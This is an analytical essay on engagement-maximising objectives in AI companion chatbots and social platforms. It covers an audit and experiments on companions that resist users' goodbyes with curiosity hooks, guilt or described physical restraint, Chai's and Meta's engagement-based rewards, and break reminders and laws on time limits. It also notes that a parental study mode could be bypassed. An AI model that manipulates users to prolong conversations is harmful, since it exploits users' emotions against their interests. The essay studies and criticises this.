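| Curiosity hook | Hints at something the user will miss | 58 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 12 |

The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling because that is its role. This explanation fits Replika less well, since it offers a single supportive companion and its rate was still 31%. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, instructions to the model or something else.

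The audit is also getting old. The replies date from before 24 May 2025, when the researchers used the audit's results in an experiment, and the apps may have changed since. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) still cited the audit's findings in August 2026.

### What users did next

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time, but did not mention this beforehand.

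In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and saw either one of the same manipulative replies or a plainer, neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a scale up to 100. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
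| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased messages, words and time. The paper's headline claim that they raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the curiosity hook. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye, and the hook added 3.37, about 14.7 times that base. The multiple is this large because the base is small. With a base of one message, the same addition would have been 3.4 times the base.

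After the hook, participants wrote an average of 17 words in total, or about five per message. The hook kept them in the conversation for another 82 seconds.

In the audit, the curiosity hook appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five commercial apps. If each tactic affects the apps' users as much as it affected people in the experiment, and the untested tactic of ignoring the goodbye has no effect, manipulation adds about half a message and 16 seconds to the average goodbye. This is small for one person, but a million goodbyes would produce about 4,300 extra hours of use. A company that judged its models by the total time users spend would therefore have reason to keep the manipulative replies.

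### Staying without enjoying it

Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use after any of the manipulative replies. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which fits with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. These explanations are less certain than the effects on use because the researchers randomised the replies but not the emotions.

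The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had claimed to grab them by the arm, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others were blunter, and one wrote "You can't stop me".

An engagement objective counts that message as a success because it adds to the message count and lengthens the session, just as a message from a delighted user would. Some of the extra use in the experiment therefore came from people trying to end the conversation.

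The study required participants to say goodbye when their time was up, so some may have been happy to continue. Paid participants may also be more patient with a chatbot than people at home, or more eager to finish. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a reply can prolong a conversation, but the effect in real apps may be quite different in size.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook works only after a longer conversation. The hook had about the same effect after 5 minutes as after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. This suggests that new users are already susceptible, but conversations this short are weak evidence about people who have used a companion for months.

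### Does manipulation drive users away?

The retention argument is that a patient company should remove replies that make people quit. The experiment on intent to quit only partly supports this. Restraint raised the intent to quit by 28 points and emotional neglect raised it by 24. Both also made people more likely to say they would criticise the app to others. The curiosity hook, which prolonged use the most, had no significant effect on either measure.

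A company that watched retention closely might therefore remove the crude replies and keep the most effective one. The evidence for this is limited, because participants read one exchange from an imaginary app and predicted their own behaviour. People who see the same hook every evening may tire of it. Even the neutral reply scored 46 for intent to quit, which suggests that many participants had little interest in such an app to begin with.

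In the interview with Karpas, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation by curiosity hooks. His own data are a little more encouraging, because participants rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them want to leave the app. The study's newer abstract, in De Freitas's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that perceiving manipulative intent weakens the effect of curiosity on use. If that is right, teaching people to recognise the hook could help, though a company could respond by writing subtler ones.

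### Rewarding the next message

Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking may be one source of clinging replies. Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, described such a system in a 2023 paper by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The chatbot generated four possible replies to each message. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

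Chai trained the scoring model on records of past conversations. In the simplest version, it labelled a reply 1 (engaging) if the user wrote again and 0 (unengaging) if not. This penalises a good goodbye. If a user writes that they are going to bed, "Sleep well" will usually be the last message and get a 0, while an unfinished story may draw another message and get a 1. A scoring model trained on enough such cases could learn to score the story higher, even if nobody at the company had thought about goodbyes.

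The label is bounded for each reply but not for the whole conversation, so a longer conversation can still earn more.

Chai also trained a scoring model to predict whether the user would accept a reply without asking the chatbot to try again. It compared both signals, separately and combined, in a 30-day live experiment. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot with no scoring model.

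| Event that the scoring model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would write again lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Predicting whether the user would accept the reply doubled that retention gain and hardly changed conversation length. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real, but the third row may not be better than the second. Accepting a reply is much closer to being satisfied than continuing to write, and here predicting acceptance was also better for the business.

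The paper's abstract claims that a 70% increase in conversation length translates into a rise in retention of more than 30%. The experiment doesn't support that link, because the combination that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The paper also has placeholders where some results should be, so its smaller claims deserve caution.

Data from another chatbot also suggest that longer sessions need not bring people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined users of Zo, an earlier social chatbot. Users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them, and those with the most sessions tended to have shorter ones. This is only a correlation. Long sessions may wear people out, or some people may use a chatbot intensively for a day or two and then lose interest.

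Chai's next paper nevertheless put more weight on how much time users spent. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call retention the industry standard but say it may not match what they care about. Their main objective is the average time spent per visiting user. They tested a chatbot that picks one of three small models at random to write each reply, and reported more engagement and better retention than with GPT-3.5, a much larger model. They treat longer conversations as evidence of quality, but did not ask users whether they had wanted to stay.

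Meta has since used similar methods on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. The main training reward comes from human annotators, who rank possible replies by how engaging they are. The team also predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes, partly to choose training examples.

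Seven of the eight models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in live tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The models also became much better at following instructions about their characters, so some of the extra use may have come from a better product. But each test lasted seven days, which is too short to detect a reversal like the one in Facebook's year-long notification test.

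The link between these rewards and clinging replies remains a guess. Chai published the clearest account of rewarding continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five commercial apps in the audit. Chai may have changed its training before the audit, or the characters on the other apps may have been more possessive.

### When company is the need

Time to success makes no sense as an objective for people who want company, because they come for the conversation itself and the objective would favour the companion that ended it fastest. A housebound person who talks to a companion for two hours every evening may get two hours of benefit. People can also become very attached to these products. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship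 with their companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described reactions similar to grief.

De Freitas and colleagues cite some evidence of benefit from their earlier research, which found that AI companions reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. This does not show that longer use is better. It is consistent with a short daily conversation being enough to help, though a week is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts.

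*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports a randomised trial that assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The trial varied whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot and whether the conversations were personal. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes.

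The trial did not randomly assign how much participants used the chatbot, so it can't show that heavy use caused the harm. Someone going through a bad month may become lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more. According to the paper, high use alone can't explain the outcomes. To separate cause from effect, researchers could offer one group unlimited conversation and another 15 minutes a day, then compare their loneliness and social contact several months later.

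Time spent is therefore a poor measure of either benefit or harm. Three invented users show what a company would need to know instead:

| User | Minutes a day | Loneliness out of 100, before and after | Weekly hours with friends, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 70, 45 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 90 | 55, 48 | 8, 3 |
| Cara | 15 | 60, 45 | 5, 6 |

Ann and Ben score equally on an engagement objective, and Cara scores lowest. Capping the score at 30 minutes a day narrows the difference but keeps the order. Suppose the company instead used a satisficing target, which a user meets if their loneliness score is 50 or below and their time with friends has not fallen. Ann and Cara would meet it, but Ben would not, even though he became less lonely. Ann's 90 minutes would be acceptable under this target, but it would give the company no reason to increase Cara's 15 minutes to 90.

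This kind of target has several problems. The company would have to survey users for months, and those who felt worst might not reply. It could raise its success rate by attracting people who were never lonely. Users' loneliness may also change for reasons unrelated to the app, so the company would need a comparison group. It is also debatable whether a private company should decide how much time its users ought to spend with friends.

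### Caps and goodbyes

A cap on minutes is cruder but easier to apply. The main objection to it is weaker than it seems, because the cap limits only how many minutes the company counts towards its objective. Ann could still talk for 90 minutes under a 30-minute cap, but the company would no longer train its model or choose new features to keep her there for longer. The drawback is that it would also lose an incentive to make her last hour better.

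The cap needs a sensible unit. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a field experiment on Agnes AI, a chat service that gave each user one permanent conversation, so a cap per conversation would be a lifetime cap. A daily cap would be more practical, but the company could still gain by persuading people to return every day.

Another option is to score the reply to a goodbye, giving it 1 if it lets the user leave and 0 if it tries to keep them. This is easy to check, and the two coders in the audit agreed almost perfectly for most of the apps. It would also remove the penalty that Chai's first label placed on "Sleep well". However, it would cover few sessions, since only 11.5% of the Flourish conversations contained a goodbye. An app could also game it by introducing the unfinished story a minute before the user tried to leave, or by sending a notification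 the next morning.

A harder problem is that a companion can create the need it then meets. The MIT and OpenAI paper cites research in which people who depended on Replika often felt that it had needs and that they had to look after it. Harvard D3, a research institute, discusses a 2026 working paper in which De Freitas treats AI companions as objects of both attachment and caregiving. If an app tells a user that it will be lonely without them, the user may return out of a real wish to comfort it. An objective that counted needs met would credit the app for that visit, even though the app created the need. Google's count of user needs has a similar weakness.

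### Bounded targets at Chai and Flourish

Chai has tested something close to a satisficing target with real users. The app asks people to rate some replies from one to four stars. Irvine and colleagues trained three models to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, at least three, or four. Aiming for at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and aiming for at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. Aiming for four lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

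The researchers conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. This modestly supports "good enough" targets, though 84% of all ratings were four stars, so a four-star rating may have carried little information. More importantly, Chai chose between the targets by conversation length, so a threshold for each reply served an objective with no upper limit, much as Twitter's personal limits on notifications served daily use. Meta also judges its characters by engagement, so neither Chai's nor Meta's published work describes a bounded objective for the product as a whole.

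Flourish is the most promising exception, but the evidence is narrow. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate under the same test is probably below 1.5%. This is enough to show that a companion app can reliably accept a goodbye. The comparison with Replika is especially useful because both apps offer one supportive companion rather than a choice of dramatic characters.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to Flourish's focus on well-being. That is plausible, but Flourish is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it had no advertisements or paid extras. One app isn't enough to tell which of these mattered. The audit also covered only goodbyes after a short exchange, so Flourish might still encourage longer use in the middle of a conversation or through notifications.

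The audit also doesn't show what Flourish trains its model on or how it chooses between versions. A company can fix its app's replies and still choose between versions by engagement, as with general assistants, so the audit can't establish that Flourish has a bounded objective.

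## Time limits, break reminders and the laws that require them

A company can keep its objective unchanged and limit the product instead. It might remind people to take a break, lock the app after two hours, turn off autoplay, or end a feed with a notice that there are no new posts. Such limits appeal to regulators, probably because anyone can see whether they exist, which isn't true of a training reward or a launch criterion.

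Even with a time limit or break reminder in place, a ranking program trained on watch time still scores higher when people watch more. If a reminder cuts average use by five minutes a day, the program is fully rewarded for recovering those minutes. If unusually gripping videos keep people watching after a reminder, it may learn to show them then, even if nobody intends it to. Staff who are judged on time spent also have a reason to make the reminder small, late or easy to dismiss.

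A lock that users can't override is harder to undermine, but it still differs from a cap in the objective. Three invented teenagers show how:

| Teenager | Minutes a day without a lock | Minutes with a two-hour lock | Minutes counted under a 30-minute cap in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ella | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Finn | 200 | 120 | 30 |

The lock affects only Finn's use, so the company can still gain by raising Dev's from 30 minutes to 120. The cap removes the company's reason to prolong anyone's use, but Finn can still spend 200 minutes if he wants to. A lock works even if the software is designed to keep people watching, and a company could combine it with a cap.

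An end-of-feed notice is weaker than a time limit or a break reminder. If recommended posts follow it, the feed hasn't ended, and someone scrolling quickly may barely notice the message.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok prompts teenagers once they have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Faulty redactions in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky revealed the company's internal test of the prompt in October 2024. According to the complaint, as reported by Louisville Public Media (2024), the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The average probably includes some teenagers who never reached 60 minutes. If only half of the teenagers saw the prompt, it reduced use among those who did by about 3 minutes a day.

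According to the complaint, TikTok judged the prompt by three measures. The first was better public trust through media coverage, and none was teenagers' screen time. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports a further allegation that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and a company might reasonably review any change with a large effect. But if the claims are accurate, TikTok reconsidered the prompt because it did what the public thought it was meant to do. A company with a bounded objective would have had much less reason to reconsider it.

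### Limits that people choose for themselves

Limits can work much better when the user wants them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in a randomised trial with American adults who installed an app on their Android phones (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Some of the 1,933 participants could use the app to set their own daily limit for each social media app (The Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). They usually couldn't override a limit immediately, so a limit set in the morning still had some effect that night.

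Access to these limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, a figure also reported in REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. This is about 15 times the effect of TikTok's prompt, but the comparison is rough because the trial covered several apps and studied adult volunteers, while TikTok tested one app on teenagers who may not have wanted any limit.

The researchers also estimated that poor self-control added an average of 48 minutes a day to people's use, beyond what they would have chosen in advance. The limits removed a little under half of this excess. The Hamilton Project reports that the excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%. A single limit for everyone would therefore interrupt many people who have little need of it and be too loose for others.

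In the two-selves model, these limits let the reflective self decide in advance how long the impulsive self can continue. Users can also base them on information that only they have, which a company choosing a cap can't do. But the limits only work if people set them, and people who volunteer for a study may be unusually willing to do so. If only 2% of users set a limit, in line with platform staff's estimate for recommendation controls, and each saves 22 minutes a day, average use across all users falls by about 26 seconds a day.

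The researchers suggest that governments could require platforms and device makers to build in such tools. Device makers are probably the better choice, because they lose less when someone spends less time on TikTok.

### ChatGPT's break reminder

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The announcement showed a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users could still stop, but neither button was labelled as a way to end the session.

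In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the conversation within five minutes in nearly half of the cases where a reminder appeared, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's reminders worked better than TikTok's, even though the result sounds far better. Suppose 48 of 100 conversations stop within five minutes of a reminder. If 40 would have stopped anyway, the reminder accounts for only 8. The figure also includes people who paused and came back, so it doesn't show how much time the reminder saved.

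OpenAI could test the reminder's effect by randomly withholding it from some long conversations and comparing total use over the following week. It could also ask both groups whether they had got what they came for, since a reminder can interrupt something useful. More than 80% of the teenagers with sessions of over three hours had made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). A single request was enough to count, so the rest of the session could have been about anything. Still, session length alone is clearly not enough to distinguish revision for an exam from compulsive use.

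Reminders that a chatbot isn't human carry another risk. People who use a companion app because they have nobody else to talk to may feel worse after seeing one, and others may ignore it because they already know. Neither TikTok's test nor OpenAI's figures help to estimate these effects, so laws that require the reminders rely on a largely untested assumption.

Weak limits may also reassure parents too much. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens lets parents set Study Hours, during which it is supposed to guide a pupil through a problem instead of simply answering. Testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting "@study" from the start of a message, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warned that such protections could give parents false confidence. OpenAI disputed the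 institute's findings on alerts to parents, saying that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts became active, but this does not explain the problem with Study Hours.

### Meta's two-hour limit

The largest use of time limits so far comes from a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Outlook India's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement Explained* reports that the judge approved the agreement.

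Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* lists the settlement's main terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day across both apps combined, and only a parent can allow more. Most of each app, apart from messaging, closes between midnight and 6 am by default. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and remind them when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. It must silence most notifications overnight and during school hours.

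Personalised recommendations and autoplay stay on by default. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed or turn off autoplay, and parents can make these choices for them, but few people adjust such controls, so most teenagers will probably keep the defaults. Meta can therefore go on training its feed to fill the two hours, which don't include time spent on direct messages.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified in the trial, compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026). He expects some teenagers to put the phone down at the limit but still crave more, because the design hasn't changed. He is right that a time limit doesn't improve the time teenagers still spend on the app, but the comparison is a little unfair, since an hour on Instagram, unlike an hour of smoking, can be harmless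 or even useful.

Béjar was more positive about the rules on age checks because they measure "effectiveness, not effort". Meta must meet specific goals for how often it mistakes a minor for an adult, and outsiders will regularly audit its methods. These rules also affect the time limit, because a 15-year-old whom Meta treats as an adult has no limit. The time limit would be measured by its effectiveness too if auditors also reported how long teenagers spend on the apps, including those who get around the limit.

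A teenager who reaches the limit can open another company's app. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions. *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to join it. Meta could owe more if they do, so it may consider losing teenagers to rivals worse than paying more, although the appeal is also good publicity.

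### What the rules regulate

A rule about prolonged use can target the objective, the product's behaviour or the clock. Most of the binding rules use the clock:

| Rule or case | What it targets | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Clock, for known minors | Users, through private lawsuits | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Clock | State attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
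| China's interim measures | Behaviour and clock | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| US inquiry into companion chatbots | None, but it asks about engagement | Federal Trade Commission | Study, with no known published result |
| EU case on TikTok's addictive design | Behaviour, clock and recommender | European Commission | Preliminary findings |
| EU case on TikTok's "For You" feed | Recommender, including its use of watch time | European Commission | Preliminary findings |

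### California and New York

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to give users they know are minors a clear notice at least every three hours of continuing use. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the law also regulates some chatbot behaviour, including responses to talk of suicide, and requires operators to report each year on crisis referrals. Those reports don't cover whether users took a break.

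An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An analysis of the July version, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), still describes a duty to prevent manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, but the enacted law omits that duty.

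This was a significant loss because, under the earlier wording, a company that chose replies by predicting whether the user would write again, as Chai did, would have had trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps against encouraging higher response rates. Under the enacted law, it can use the same scoring model and add a notice every three hours. But the earlier wording was very broad. A chatbot that asks a useful follow-up question also encourages a response, so courts would have had to decide which questions were acceptable.

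OpenAI says that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. Companion apps may have longer sessions, but if their users behave at all similarly, few minors will ever see the three-hour reminder. If the app restarts the clock after a meal, someone could talk for 2 hours and 50 minutes before dinner and again afterwards without seeing one. An operator could also technically comply by showing the notice and then having the character beg the user to stay. And since the duty depends on knowing that a user is a minor, an operator has some reason not to find out.

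New York's law also covers adults but requires less. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The section doesn't require a reminder to take a break. State lawmaker Alex Bores argued that the interruption would disrupt a growing emotional attachment, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. But an app could comply with a standard sentence that regular users soon stop reading.

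The two states also enforce their laws differently. California lets people sue, while in New York only the attorney general can act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes. New York's penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In either state, it is fairly easy to establish whether a notice appeared. It would be much harder to show that a company had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, but neither state's notice rule requires anyone to investigate that.

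### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates more of what the chatbot does. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Just Security, an online law journal, Article 8 forbids providers from indulging users so much that they become dependent or addicted, or their real relationships suffer. The article also prohibits emotional manipulation that pushes users towards decisions against their own interests. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence.

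The rules also require a break reminder after two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age. Providers must offer a mode for minors with time limits and alerts to guardians, and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This requirement comes closest to addressing the clinging replies that De Freitas and colleagues found, but a provider could technically comply by showing an exit button while the companion pleads with the user not to press it. Whether the pleading breaks Article 8 would depend on how officials interpret manipulation and the user's interests. They might not consider a curiosity hook that takes up 82 seconds of the user's time serious enough.

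Article 8 is vague, which makes it harder to evade than a three-hour timer because a provider can't be sure that any particular design complies. The vagueness also gives officials a lot of discretion. The rule concerns effects on users rather than the training reward, so a provider could still use conversation length as a reward, provided the result didn't induce dependence. Both a regulator and a provider trying to comply would need several months of user data to tell whether it did.

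### The US companion inquiry

In September 2025 America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and Snap, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies "monetize user engagement" and how they test for harm before and after release. The FTC used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so a company can comply by answering the questions without changing anything, including its chatbot's objective.

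The inquiry could still be valuable because it can obtain internal records that outside researchers testing chatbots can't see. No report from it appears to be public. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which the FTC confirmed in autumn 2026 and which concerns risks to consumers from increasingly autonomous AI.

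### The European Commission's cases against TikTok

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender. The Commission said that TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and don't seem to help people control their use, and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

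The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. Requiring breaks to be "effective" is stricter than the American notice rules. A prompt that reduces use by 1.5 minutes a day could satisfy a law that requires a prompt, but would be hard to defend as an effective break. The Commission also criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Both measures would help check whether a new design works, though neither distinguishes compulsive use from use that people value.

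In November, further preliminary findings against TikTok came closer to addressing the recommender's objective. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

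According to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using watch time to recommend videos and give more weight to what users say they want. It also warned that the "Not interested" button might not be enough to change a feed. TikTok rejected the findings as fundamentally inaccurate and said it gives users direct control over what they watch.

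Removing watch time from the ranking score wouldn't bound the score. TikTok could rank by likes, replays and the share of each video watched, which together might predict watch time quite well. It could also still use time spent to decide which version of the feed to launch. To detect this, the Commission would have to examine how TikTok chooses between versions, which it is better placed to do than most outsiders because it has already analysed TikTok's internal data and documents.

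TikTok can reply to the findings before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts that turnover at over €30 billion for 2025, so the maximum fine would be over €1.8 billion. The findings were still preliminary in mid-November, when Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, called for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. In July the Commission also asked Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. None of these cases has yet forced a platform to change its objective.
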